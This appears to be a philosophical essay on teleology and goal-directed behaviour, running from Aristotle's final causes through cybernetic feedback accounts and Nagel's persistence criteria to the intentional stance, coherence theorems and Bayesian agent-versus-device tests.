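# Goal-Directed Behaviour: Teleological Explanation or Extrinsic Specification

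## What teleological explanation is, and what it means to specify a goal from outside

A teleological explanation explains why something happens or exists by citing the end (Greek *telos*) it serves, as in "she walks to keep fit" or "the heart beats in order to pump blood". Biologists, doctors and engineers use such explanations daily, but philosophers disagree about what makes them true. Some hold that certain systems really have ends, and that nobody can fully explain what those systems do without mentioning those ends. Others hold that one can state a system's goal wholly in terms taken from outside it: its observed behaviour, an observer's model, the intention of a designer or user, or its surroundings. This second approach is called extrinsic specification.

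A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. Kidneys pass more water out of the body when the blood holds too much of it, and less when the blood holds too little. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel treated this regulation of blood water as a textbook goal-directed process, with a water content of 90 per cent as the goal, as Okasha (2022) recounts in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. Described this way, the two cases look much alike. But 20 degrees seems to be the thermostat's goal because someone set the dial there, and nobody set a dial for the kidney. Either something else gives the kidney its goal, perhaps its history or its role in keeping the animal alive, or the goal is only a convenient way for physiologists to talk. A theorist can also reply that self-correction is enough for a goal, but then the person who set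 the dial isn't what makes 20 degrees the thermostat's goal either.

### The four causes

The vocabulary of the debate is Greek. Aristotle, in *Physics (Selections)*, held that people do not think they know a thing until they have grasped the "why" of it, and he counted four kinds of answer to a why-question. His word for these answers, usually translated as "causes", is broader than the English one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* recommends thinking of a cause here as a type of explanation. Take a bronze statue:

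- The material cause is what the statue consists of, the bronze.
- The formal cause is the form or pattern that makes a thing the kind of thing it is, here the statue's shape.
- The efficient cause is what brings the change about. Aristotle names the art of bronze-casting, not the individual caster. This is the nearest of the four to the ordinary modern sense of "cause".
- The final cause is the end for the sake of which something happens or exists. The caster prepares the mould and melts the metal for the sake of the finished statue.

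Aristotle thought that some things, such as an eclipse of the moon, have no final cause. He also thought that the last stage of a process is its end only if it is also the best stage, so he found it absurd of a poet to treat death as the end for which a man was born. His concept of a final cause therefore includes a standard of good and bad.

Aristotle also distinguished nature from craft. Animals, plants and their parts have an internal source of motion and rest, which a bed or a coat has only through the natural material it is made of. He borrowed an example from the sophist Antiphon. If someone buried a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would be wood, not another bed. The bed's form came from a carpenter, but sometimes the user specifies the form, as when a helmsman prescribes the shape of a helm and leaves the choice of wood to the maker.

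In living things the formal and final causes often coincide. A growing child develops towards the mature human form, which is both what a human being is and what the growth is for. The parent that began the process has the same form, which is why Aristotle repeatedly says that man is born from man. None of this requires a mind. Spiders and swallows do not deliberate, and Aristotle observed that skilled craftsmen do not either. If the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, he wrote, the wood would produce ships by nature.

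Aristotle's main argument for ends in nature is that front teeth come up sharp and molars broad always or nearly always, which is too regular to be a coincidence, and what is not a coincidence must be for an end. He was answering the suggestion that the usefulness of teeth is a coincidence, just as rain falls because vapour cools and the corn happens to grow. On this view, teeth grow as they do by necessity, and animals with a useful arrangement survive while the others perish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats Aristotle's argument as an inference to the best explanation rather than a proof, which seems right. The argument's weak point is the assumption that coincidence and ends are the only possible explanations. Darwin's theory offers another explanation of the regular fit between teeth and diet, through inheritance and selection. Even Darwin's contemporaries disagreed about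 whether he had removed final causes from biology or given them a new basis.

### Goal, function and purpose

A goal is a state or outcome that the behaviour of a whole system aims at, whereas a function is what a part, trait or tool is for. Okasha illustrates the difference with a stag's antlers. We can sensibly ask what they are for but not what their goal is, because only behaviour and processes can have goals, and antlers do nothing of their own accord. When an animal's behaviour has a goal, we can usually attribute that goal to the animal too. For example, reaching a warmer climate is the goal of the migration and also the swallow's goal in flying south. The same is not always true of functions. Strictly speaking, then, a kidney has a function, while the regulation of blood water, a process in the whole body, has a goal.

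A behaviour's function and its goal often match. If a bird dances to attract mates, Okasha notes, it makes practically no difference whether we call attracting them the dance's function or its goal. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright described a case where the two differ. Certain freshwater plankton rise and sink over the course of the day, and Wright argued that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant. An experimenter can show this with artificial lamps, but watching the plankton follow a lamp would not reveal the movement's function, which Wright took to be a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha accepts the distinction but says the benefit is more likely to be escape from predators. On either account, following the light helps the plankton because the light level is correlated with something else that benefits them.

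"Purpose" is the loosest of these words, and many writers use it for both. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr reserved "purposive behavior" for cases in which an animal acts to attain a goal that it represents mentally, which he thought common among mammals and birds. Philosophers more often ask whether a purpose is intrinsic, meaning that the thing has it regardless of what anyone intends for it or says about it. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, a dissertation on teleology in biology and cybernetics, describes the traditional contrast between artifacts and organisms. A knife gets its purpose from whoever makes or uses it, while organisms appear to pursue their own growth, survival and reproduction by their own activity, an idea Kant developed into an account of natural purposes.

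### Three senses of "extrinsic"

People call a goal "extrinsic" for three quite different reasons, though if intrinsic purposes are those a thing has in its own right, extrinsic ones should be all the rest.

A thing can have a goal because a designer or user assigned it one, as with a knife or a thermostat. *Teleology in the Later Middle Ages* (Pasnau, 2020) explains that Thomas Aquinas applied this idea to everything in nature that lacks reason. Aquinas argued that a thing that cannot grasp the concept of an end cannot direct itself to one, so a rational being must direct it, as an archer directs an arrow. For natural things, that being is God. On this view, a kidney's goal comes from outside it, just as a thermostat's does. The twentieth-century philosopher Hans Jonas made the opposite point against enthusiasts for self-regulating machines. He thought they had confused serving a purpose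 with carrying one out.

People also call a goal extrinsic when it belongs to an observer's description. An engineer who has never opened a thermostat could model it as preferring temperatures near 20 degrees and predict its behaviour very well. The model might be a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to the outcomes the system supposedly prefers. Another example is Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires. In Okasha's summary, Dennett thinks we should ask whether treating the system this way helps, and that it is a mistake to ask whether the beliefs and desires are really there. Okasha also considers a more deflating possibility. A firefly's display, a tadpole's metamorphosis and the production of immune cells work by quite different mechanisms, and perhaps all they share is that they remind people of somebody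 trying to do something. He leaves the question open. If such processes turned out to contain an inner representation of the goal that helps to produce them, the goals would be as objective as anything else in biology.

Finally, the direction may come from the system's surroundings. Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock hold that goal-directed systems sit inside larger physical structures, which they call fields, that direct the systems' behaviour without wholly determining it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) gives the example of an embryo, in which a gradient of gene expression directs the cells within it.

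An account can be extrinsic in one of these ways but not in the others. McShea and Babcock's account requires no designer, and a gradient in an embryo exists whether or not anybody models it. For Aquinas, ends come from a designer, but God gives natural things their ends by giving them natures, so a stone or a plant then follows its own inclination.

Thermostats have caused confusion about whether a machine's goal is intrinsic or extrinsic. In 1943 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, with Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow, wrote a short paper that helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. They credited feedback machines, such as thermostats and homing torpedoes, with "intrinsic" purposeful behaviour, meaning that the machine's activity heads for a definite final condition, as a clock's does not. The torpedo's purpose is intrinsic by this definition but extrinsic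 in two other senses, because engineers chose the target and the three men identified goals purely from outward behaviour, not from inner workings.

Nahas objects that extrinsic purpose cannot be the only kind, because it depends on someone who has purposes of their own. A knife, for example, has a purpose only because such a person made it or uses it. This is a strong argument against explaining every goal by assignment, since whoever assigns a goal must already have goals. It is much weaker against McShea and Babcock, because the fields they describe do not assign goals.

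### The complaints against final causes, and "teleonomy"

Medieval philosophers already knew the best-known objection to final causes, which is that something that does not yet exist, and perhaps never will, cannot be a cause. Avicenna replied that the end already exists in the agent's mind and acts as a cause from there. A man who wants a bath, for example, has the bath in mind before he sets out. On this account, a kidney has a final cause only if some mind has the kidney's end in view. Aquinas was willing to posit such a mind, but William of Ockham, at least as a philosopher, was not. Ockham believed on faith that God has a plan for everything, but Pasnau shows that he denied reason could establish this. He thought the nature of fire was enough to explain why it heats wood and does not cool it.

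The modern list of objections to teleological notions comes mostly from Mayr, who gave four in 1988. He objected that they seem to invoke a special life-force, that they seem to make future outcomes cause present traits, that for both reasons they look incompatible with mechanistic explanation, and that they attribute minds to mindless things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a fifth objection, that nobody can test them.

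These complaints vary in strength. Some biologists did believe in vital forces, including Hans Driesch with his "entelechy", but one can speak of ends without believing in such forces. The complaint about minds does not apply to Aristotle, whose natural ends involve no beliefs or desires. The complaint about untestability is hard to reconcile with Wright's plankton, where moving a lamp tests what the animals are aiming at. Every account has to answer the complaint about backward causation, because an end does come after the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

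The biologist Colin Pittendrigh offered a way round it in 1958. His colleagues had grown so wary of final causes that they would write that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore to lay them. Pittendrigh proposed the word "teleonomy" for the end-directedness of living things, so that biologists could recognise and describe it without a commitment to "Aristotelian teleology as an efficient causal principle". That phrase describes Aristotle poorly, since he kept final and efficient causes apart. Pittendrigh thought engineers had helped make the language of ends respectable by building end-seeking machines. Natural selection would provide the causal explanation, since it accounts for how organisms came to have such organisation.

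Biologists quickly adopted the word but disagreed about its meaning. In 1974, Mayr redefined it to cover processes that owe their goal-directedness to a program, especially a genetic one. The social psychologist Floyd Allport had coined the same word in 1937 for describing people's behaviour by the purposes they seem to be carrying out, though Nahas finds no evidence that Pittendrigh knew this. Nahas mainly criticises Pittendrigh for assuming, without explaining why, that anything organised has an end, including an army or a tidy room. Biologists could use the new word to say that a turtle's behaviour has an end, but they still had no account of what makes that true.

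### What a good account has to do

Any account of goals has to exclude some things. A marble released anywhere in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, and a pendulum with friction settles at its lowest point after any push, yet few people would say that either has a goal. Accounts of function must likewise exclude some effects, since noses hold up glasses but that is not their function.

An account of goal-directed behaviour must also allow for failure. A salmon may swim towards the stream where it hatched even though the stream has dried up. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry pointed out in 1918 that a person can hunt for a pin when there is no pin to find. In such cases the goal cannot be the state the system actually reaches or an object that attracts it. Aristotle also saw the need to allow for failure, and compared monstrous births, which he considered failures of nature, to a doctor's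 pouring out the wrong dose. An account therefore needs a norm, a standard by which a system's state or behaviour counts as success or failure. Similarly, an account of functions is expected to explain malfunction, though not every philosopher of biology accepts this requirement.

A teleological explanation must also say what the goal explains. A thermostat's sensor and switch seem enough to explain why the heating came on at six o'clock, without mentioning its goal. The goal does still explain why somebody built the thermostat that way and put it on the wall. Nobody built the kidney, but its goal might explain why animals have kidneys, or why the correction runs towards one level of water rather than another. If it explains neither, then "the goal is 90 per cent water" only summarises what the body does, and physiologists could drop it without losing any of the explanation.

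## Goals as self-correcting behaviour

The most direct way to state a system's goal from outside is to infer it from what the system does. If a room keeps returning to 20 degrees after people open windows or light the oven, then 20 degrees is the goal, regardless of who set the thermostat. Engineers and philosophers developed this idea from the 1940s to the 1970s. They hoped to keep the useful part of teleology, the talk of aims and success, and drop the mysterious part.

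### The 1943 classification

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed to study any object purely through its inputs and outputs. An input is any outside event that modifies the object, and an output is any change that the object produces in its surroundings. They left the object's inner structure to a separate inquiry, which they called "functional" analysis (this has nothing to do with function in the sense of what a part is for). Behaviour is then any change in the object relative to its surroundings. Since that covers nearly everything, they narrowed it by a series of divisions:

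- Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it. It is passive if the energy comes from outside, as when somebody throws a stone.
- Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a goal. Otherwise it is purposeless, or random.
- Purposeful behaviour is "teleological" if signals from the goal correct it along the way. A frog's strike at a fly is too fast for this, so it is purposeful but not teleological.
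- Teleological behaviour is predictive if the object aims at where its target is going to be. An amoeba merely follows the source it reacts to, but a cat runs towards the place the mouse is heading for.

On this scheme, a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event, as when a torpedo hits a ship. The three men conceded that "may be interpreted" was vague wording, but they denied that purpose is always a matter of interpretation. Someone who decides to drink from a glass selects the goal of bringing it to the mouth, and the right muscles contract automatically. They thought physiologists who stimulated the motor areas of the brain had failed to reproduce voluntary action because the electrode sets off a movement without a purpose. The argument is plausible, but it fits badly with their method because what a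 person selects is neither an input nor an output.

The theory centres on negative feedback, in which the error, the gap between the present state and the goal, drives a change that reduces it. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices, describes the governor that James Watt invented for steam engines in 1788. Two metal balls spin on a shaft that the engine turns. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. If it slows too much, the balls drop and the valve opens again. Positive feedback amplifies changes, as when a microphone too close to its loudspeaker produces a howl.

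Correction can also go wrong. A machine that follows a moving light may overshoot, correct too strongly and swing more and more widely until it misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings further as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. From this similarity, they suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

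Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) defines teleology as behaviour controlled by negative feedback, and holds that purpose in this sense is "quite independent of causality, initial or final". It argues that when scientists rejected backward causation, they also discarded the concept of purpose. Under this definition, a target-seeking torpedo can be both teleological and fully deterministic.

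It is less clear how purpose could be independent of causality altogether. *The Engineering of Purpose* takes this to mean that present causes have present effects, but in a circle. Nahas objects that the wider class of purposeful behaviour, which includes the frog's strike, involves no circle. He prefers to read it as meaning that purposes belong to the description of behaviour and causes to the study of mechanisms, so anyone who treats a purpose as a backward cause has confused two inquiries. Either reading rules out backward causation, but then "the goal" only names where the torpedo's course leads. The feedback explains that course, because the ship's present position steers the torpedo and the future collision does not. The three men nevertheless called the torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", in contrast to a gun, which anyone can fire at random.

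### Taylor's broken clock

The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* printed a criticism by the philosopher Richard Taylor, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and Taylor's rejoinder. Taylor's *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) attacked the 1943 paper's definitions. If behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, a static object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. The definition of a goal depends on the word "correlation", which the 1943 paper used once and never defined.

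Taylor also gave counterexamples, which Nahas recounts. A clock that happens to break down at midnight on 1 January has reached a final condition with a definite correlation in time to another event, so by the definition it seems to have had a purpose. The 1943 paper had given roulette as an example of a device designed for purposelessness, but if someone adds a weight to the wheel, it heads for a definite final condition.

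Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected to nearly everything they had written and never said what he took purpose to be. They accepted the weighted wheel as purposeful and, according to Nahas, revised their classification to include passive purposeful behaviour, with the wheel and the compass needle as examples. They also insisted that an observer must be able to recognise purpose "from the nature of the act", without studying the thing that acts. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes their example of a car following a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if the car had sensors and mechanical controls instead of a human driver.

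In the rejoinder Taylor admitted that he owed an account of purpose, and gave one in terms of desire and belief. An agent behaves purposively when it desires something in the future and believes that its behaviour will help to bring that about. The belief can be tacit. If a chair collapses under a man, we can say he believed it would hold him even if he had never thought about the chair. Taylor also doubted that anyone could pick out the goal of an inanimate process without implicitly relying on human purposes. He pointed out that the cybernetic thesis was more than thirty years old. Perry, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, had reviewed a nearly identical one in 1917, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor among the examples. Perry granted that such systems produce a constant result in varying conditions, but saw no sense in adding that they respond *in order to* produce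 it. He reserved talk of means and ends for animals that learn, because they try one act after another and keep the one that works.

The car example shows that one description of the behaviour can fit both a driver and a machine. Taylor could accept this and still hold that only the driver has a purpose, so the example doesn't settle the dispute. But his own account is too narrow for a biologist, since all it implies about kidneys and amoebae is that they have no purposes, unless they too have desires and beliefs.

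An account that tests for goals by disturbing the system can rule out the clock but not the weighted wheel. The clock stopped at midnight by accident. Oiling the part that was about to fail would have been enough to keep it running past midnight, and nothing would then have brought it back to stopping on time. But the wheel comes to rest with its heavy side down however hard anybody spins it, so it passes the test.

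### Persistence and plasticity

Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), and Ernest Nagel, in work from 1961 and 1977, built their accounts on this kind of test. The philosopher Mark Bedau gives Nagel's two criteria in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Behaviour is plastic with respect to a state if the system can reach that state by different paths or from different starting points. It is persistent if, within limits, the system adjusts when something threatens to keep it from the state. Hovering around the state or approaching it gradually is enough, even if the system never settles there exactly.

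In Nagel's blood-water example, the kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. When an animal drinks or sweats, both rates change, which brings the water content back towards 90 per cent. The system is plastic because it can correct a surplus or a shortage, large or small, and persistent because it goes on correcting after each disturbance.

These criteria improve on the 1943 definition by requiring a pattern across many possible disturbances instead of a single final condition, so the broken clock does not meet them. They also do not rely on the distinction between active and passive behaviour, which was never very firm. The forum post *The Teleological Mechanism* observes that a plant is active or passive depending on whether one considers its stored energy or the sun. McShea and Babcock later adopted persistence and plasticity for their theory of fields.

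### When there is no target

The 1943 definition requires a correlation with another object or event, as when a torpedo steers by signals from the ship. This creates a serious difficulty when the goal object doesn't exist. In Perry's example, a person hunts for a pin when there is no pin to find, and so receives no signal from one. Philosophers call this the problem of the missing goal object, and Israel Scheffler took it up in 1959 in *Thoughts on teleology*.

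Perry's solution, as Nahas reports it, was to make the object hypothetical. Finding the pin is related to the hunt as a hypothetical key is related to a real lock that it would fit. Nagel's criteria allow something similar, since they concern what a system can do as well as what it does. If there were a pin under the rug, the person would pick it up and stop looking. This works for pins, but not for impossible goals. Many people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compasses, but there are no circumstances in which they would have succeeded.

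Another solution puts the standard of success inside the system. Powers (1978), in *Analysis of Purposive Systems*, argued that an animal's behaviour is not "a show put on for the benefit of an observer". A natural control system can be organised only around the effects that reach its own inputs, because no others can matter to it. A thermostat set to 20 degrees, for example, receives no signal from the target temperature itself. It compares the actual temperature, registered by its sensor, with the dial setting. It may therefore keep the heating on all night even if an open front door in January stops the room from ever reaching 20 degrees. Similarly, a person hunting for a pin could be comparing what she sees with what a pin would look like.

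This seems the better answer, but it abandons the original method, because the dial setting is part of the thermostat's structure, which Rosenblueth and colleagues had left out. A behavioural definition works much better for the torpedo, whose target exists in the world, than for a fruitless search.

### The marble and the thermostat

Even where the target exists, persistence and plasticity let in too much. Take a thermostat that heats in proportion to the error, so that a room four degrees too cold gets twice as much extra heat as a room two degrees too cold. Assume that the ordinary heating just covers the room's losses at 20 degrees. If *e* is the number of degrees by which the room falls short, the error shrinks according to the equation

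de/dt = −ke

where *k* measures how strong the correction is. The solution is e(t) = e(0) × exp(−kt). With an error of 4 degrees at the start and *k* at 0.5 per minute, the error after two minutes is 4 × exp(−1), or about 1.5 degrees.

A marble released in a rounded bowl of thick syrup, 4 centimetres from the lowest point, obeys the same equation. Near the bottom of the bowl, gravity pulls the marble back with a force roughly proportional to its distance from the centre, and the syrup makes its speed proportional to that force. If *k* is again 0.5 per minute, the marble is about 1.5 centimetres from the centre after two minutes.

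A steady disturbance doesn't distinguish the thermostat from the marble either. Suppose a draught adds half a degree per minute to the room's error, and a steady push adds half a centimetre per minute to the marble's. Both systems settle where the correction balances the disturbance, at ke = 0.5, which gives an error of 1. When the draught and the push stop, both errors shrink towards zero. The marble passes any test of persistence or plasticity that the thermostat passes, as long as the equation holds. Yet almost nobody thinks the marble has a goal, and this is the equilibrium problem.

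One response is to accept that any self-correcting system has a goal. Nagel refused, because the concept would then apply to nearly every process and no longer distinguish anything. Bedau adds that this view would assign the wrong goals to faulty systems. For example, if diseased kidneys steadily held the blood at 85 per cent water, maintaining that level would count as their goal.

Another response is that a system has a goal only if people take an interest in the state it maintains. Bedau has good replies. If this were true, there would have been no goals before there were people, and species that nobody ever discovers would have none. A marble also doesn't acquire a goal when somebody starts to care whether it reaches the bottom of the bowl.

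The 1943 classification did exclude the marble at its first division, between active and passive behaviour. Only active behaviour could be purposeful, and the marble's is passive because the energy for its return comes from whoever pushed it up the side. Rosenblueth and Wiener could no longer use this defence after 1950, when they counted the weighted roulette wheel as purposeful.

### Six ways to exclude the marble

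Nagel looked for a further condition that kidneys meet and marbles don't. Bedau examines six versions of this condition, some from Nagel and others that a defender might try. These versions distinguish deflecting forces, which push a system away from its supposed goal, from restoring forces, which bring it back.

1. **At least two independent variables govern the system.** This is the simplest reading of a requirement that Nagel took from Sommerhoff. Two variables are independent if, within limits, any value of one can occur together with any value of the other. An idealised marble or pendulum fails the condition. But hang a pendulum's bob from a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature, and temperature and gravity are independent variables. Or hang a pendulum from a balloon, so that changes in air pressure alter its height and hence, very slightly, the pull of gravity. The rubber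 pendulum and the balloon pendulum both pass, and so do most real pendulums.
2. **There are at least two independent restoring forces.** The rubber and balloon pendulums now fail, because only gravity brings the bob back. The blood-water system passes, since it has kidneys and muscles. Unfortunately a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it passes as well.
3. **The restoring forces are independent but coordinated.** This excludes the magnetic pendulum, because gravity and magnetism do not work together. It also excludes the blood-water system. The kidneys and the muscles each respond to the water in the blood, and are no more coordinated with each other than gravity is with the magnet.
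4. **The deflecting forces are independent of the restoring forces.** All three pendulums fail, since their deflecting and restoring forces balance. But a healthy kidney system also matches each disturbance with a correction, which is just what persistence requires.
5. **They are independent apart from any balance that the system itself brings about.** Nagel proposed this in 1977 in reply to the philosopher Andrew Woodfield. If someone disconnects a Watt governor from its engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the governor's arms. Only the connection links them, not a law of nature. Bedau answers that the same is true of the bowl. If someone shatters it, nothing balances a push on the marble.
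6. **The causal connection between deflecting and restoring forces is not simple and direct.** This comes from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick. Bedau replies with an enormously complicated pendulum. It has a rubber band and an electromagnet, hangs from a second pendulum in a gravity-free chamber, and draws its power from a distant waterfall. The temperature of the chamber, and so the length of the band, depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. It still has no goal.

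Bedau's case against the first four conditions is convincing. Disconnecting a governor leaves both parts whole, but so does lifting the marble out of the bowl, which also removes the balance. The fifth condition therefore can't be defended by pointing out that shattering the bowl destroys one of the parts.

The reply to the sixth condition is weaker. Traffic on the bridge changes the length of the rubber band, but the traffic doesn't depend on where the bob is. A magnet acting on steel still pulls a displaced bob back, so most of the complexity is not part of the correction. If a sensor instead measured the bob's position and a controller set the magnet's strength accordingly, the correction would be indirect. But the pendulum would then be a feedback machine much like the torpedo, and it would no longer be obvious that it has no goal.

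The same equation describes the thermostat and the marble, but only the thermostat has a sensor between the error and the correction, and that sensor can be wrong. If someone holds an ice cube against it, the heating comes on in a warm room. The marble has no separate part that registers how far it is from the bottom, so no false reading can misdirect it.

Whether Rosenblueth and colleagues could appeal to this difference depends on how one reads them. Bedau counts them among the theorists who define goals by internal structure, such as a feedback loop. Nahas thinks they defined even feedback by inputs and outputs alone, which fits their stated method better. On Nahas's reading, the slope under the marble is an input like any other, so they have no grounds for denying that the marble has a goal. If they instead require a sensor, they can exclude the marble, but then observing behaviour is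 no longer enough to determine what has a goal.

Bedau says that structural definitions face the same problem as behavioural ones, though he argues in detail only against the behavioural ones. He proposes that the behaviour must also benefit something, so he and a defender of feedback would disagree about a sensor-controlled pendulum that is no use to anyone. Intuitions about that pendulum are much less firm than intuitions about a marble returning to the bottom of a bowl, so the equilibrium problem does not refute the structural form of the feedback account. It does refute the claim that persistence and plasticity are enough for a goal, since the marble passes tests for both. These properties are still good evidence about which state a system will return to, and experimenters can test for them.

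## Goals as the utility function that best predicts behaviour

Another way to specify goals from outside is to say that a system has a goal to the extent that treating it as pursuing that goal helps predict what it does. This differs from testing which state a system returns to after being pushed off course, a test that a marble in a bowl of syrup passes as well as a thermostat does. A physicist who knows the shape of the bowl and the thickness of the syrup can work out the marble's whole path, and gains nothing by assuming that the marble wants to reach the bottom. A chess program is much harder to predict from its code, but anyone who knows the game and assumes that the program wants to win can rule out most of its legal moves.

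### The intentional stance

The idea comes from Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting a thing's behaviour. From the physical stance, an observer applies the laws of physics to the thing's material and structure. From the design stance, she assumes it will work as its makers intended, as when she expects an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for, without knowing its mechanism. From the intentional stance, she works out what the thing ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want. She then expects it to do whatever would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true.

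Many readers took this to mean that beliefs and desires are useful fictions. Dennett answered them in a 1991 essay, "Real Patterns". He argued that a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anybody has found it. His main example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off at each tick according to how many of their neighbours are on. Some arrangements of five cells, called gliders, travel diagonally across the grid. An observer could predict a glider's path by calculating every cell at every tick, but it is much faster to assume that the glider will keep moving diagonally, at the risk of a mistake if it runs into something. An observer who only calculated cells would miss this regularity, even though it exists in the grid. In principle, somebody could build a chess computer out of such shapes, and the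 quickest way to predict that part of the grid would be to ask what a good player would do next.

The goal belongs to an observer's model, but how well that model predicts behaviour depends on the system. This makes the view stronger than the idea that goals are only a way of talking. Its defenders also have a harder task, because they must say how well a goal has to predict behaviour, and compared with what.

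### Every behaviour fits some goal

To measure how well a goal predicts behaviour, a theorist has to state the goal precisely, usually as a utility function. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supports this choice. It shows that anything whose preferences satisfy four axioms behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. One axiom rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, explains the theorem and adds that competition may favour systems that behave this way, even if nobody designed them to.

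The trouble is that everything fits it. Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives a simple recipe. Take any system, and let *h* be the history so far and *a* a possible action. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would do *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

Any system perfectly maximises a utility function that gives it the top score of 1 at each step for doing whatever it actually does. This is true even of a marble, or of a clock that breaks down at midnight. Shah was arguing that a very capable AI system need not have goals simply because its choices are coherent. A reply on the same forum, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts the argument as technically sound but holds that what matters is whether maximising utility is the best explanation of what the system does.

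People care about how outcomes come about, which is a problem for any attempt to save the theorem by allowing only utility functions that value final outcomes. For example, a traveller with a return ticket has paid to end up where she started. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, jokes in an article that the airline could claim to have exploited her, but she wouldn't mind because she wanted the trip.

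Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) addresses the problem of inferring the reward a system is maximising from its behaviour. Many rewards fit any given behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that every policy is optimal for that reward, since no policy can do better than zero. Ng and Russell therefore looked for a reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin.

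A useful goal has to be much shorter than the behaviour it describes and still rule out most of what the system might have done. The zero reward is as short as a description can be, but it predicts nothing. Shah's function predicts every step only because it contains a copy of the whole behaviour, so it is no shorter than what it describes.

Allowing the observer to attribute beliefs as well as goals makes the problem worse. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, consider a system that receives inputs and gives outputs step by step. The observer imagines an environment that the system "believes" it is in, which can be quite unlike the real one, and specifies an event that counts as success. The attribution is permissible if the system's policy maximises the probability that success happens at least once in the imagined environment. Every system has at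 least one permissible attribution. Their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves that a policy is the *only* optimal one for some imagined environment if and only if it is deterministic. For a deterministic system, the observer can always imagine an environment in which any departure from what the system actually does makes success impossible. A random policy is a mixture of deterministic ones and can be optimal only if the policies in the mixture are equally good, so it is never the only optimal one.

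McGregor and colleagues prove that if a system is optimal under one reading, it remains optimal when the observer updates the attributed beliefs on the assumption that success has not yet happened. Suppose a castaway has two flares and wants a ship to see at least one. He fires the first, and there is a 90 per cent chance that the ship saw it. If the ship saw it, the ship is now to the east, and otherwise it is to the west. He should fire the second flare to the west, although the ship is probably in the east, because the second flare only matters if the ship did not see the first. An observer who assumed that he was aiming at the ship's most likely position would call this a mistake.

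They call the result about randomness "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for distinguishing agents from non-agents by whether their behaviour is optimal for something. But they concede that their framework leaves out a crucial part of Dennett's view, that the intentional stance is far more useful for some systems than for others. They doubt that anybody would ever learn much from interpreting a system as believing it must do exactly what it does. The theorem therefore does not refute the predictive account, provided that someone can say what makes one prediction better than another.

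### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed a contest between two kinds of description. A "device" description states directly what the system does in response to each input. An "agent" description states what the system is trying to achieve and derives its actions from that. The observer starts with equal confidence in both kinds and updates by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. With equal starting probabilities, the rule is

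P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

Suppose a robot turns left or right at each of six junctions. Under the agent description, the robot is heading for the exit and takes the correct turn 90 per cent of the time. Under the device description, it turns left 90 per cent of the time, wherever the exit is. Each description starts with a probability of one half.

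If the way out is left, right, right, left, right, left and the robot takes it, the agent description gives this behaviour a probability of 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. The device description gives it 0.9³ × 0.1³, or about 0.0007. The probability that the robot is an agent rises from one half to 0.53 / (0.53 + 0.0007), or about 99.9 per cent. If the robot turns left six times in the same maze, the two likelihoods are swapped, and the probability that it is a device rises to about 99.9 per cent. If the way out is six left turns and the robot takes it, both descriptions give 0.53, so the observer's probability that the robot is an agent stays at one half.

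Orseau and colleagues find that last kind of tie in Dennett's thermostat. "If it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour. A falling stone is clearly a device, since a wish to reach the ground wouldn't explain why its path is a parabola. The policy network of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is at the other extreme. It reacts to each position without searching ahead, but describing its reactions in full takes an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes one line.

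In their experiments, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacts only to its last move and what is in front of it. It can face six kinds of thing after any of four moves, which makes 24 situations. With four moves to choose from in each, there are 4²⁴ possible sets of reactions. An agent heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some unknown rate of error. Orseau and colleagues gave the mixture of devices and the mixture of agents a starting probability of one half each.

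| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Hundreds of millions to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
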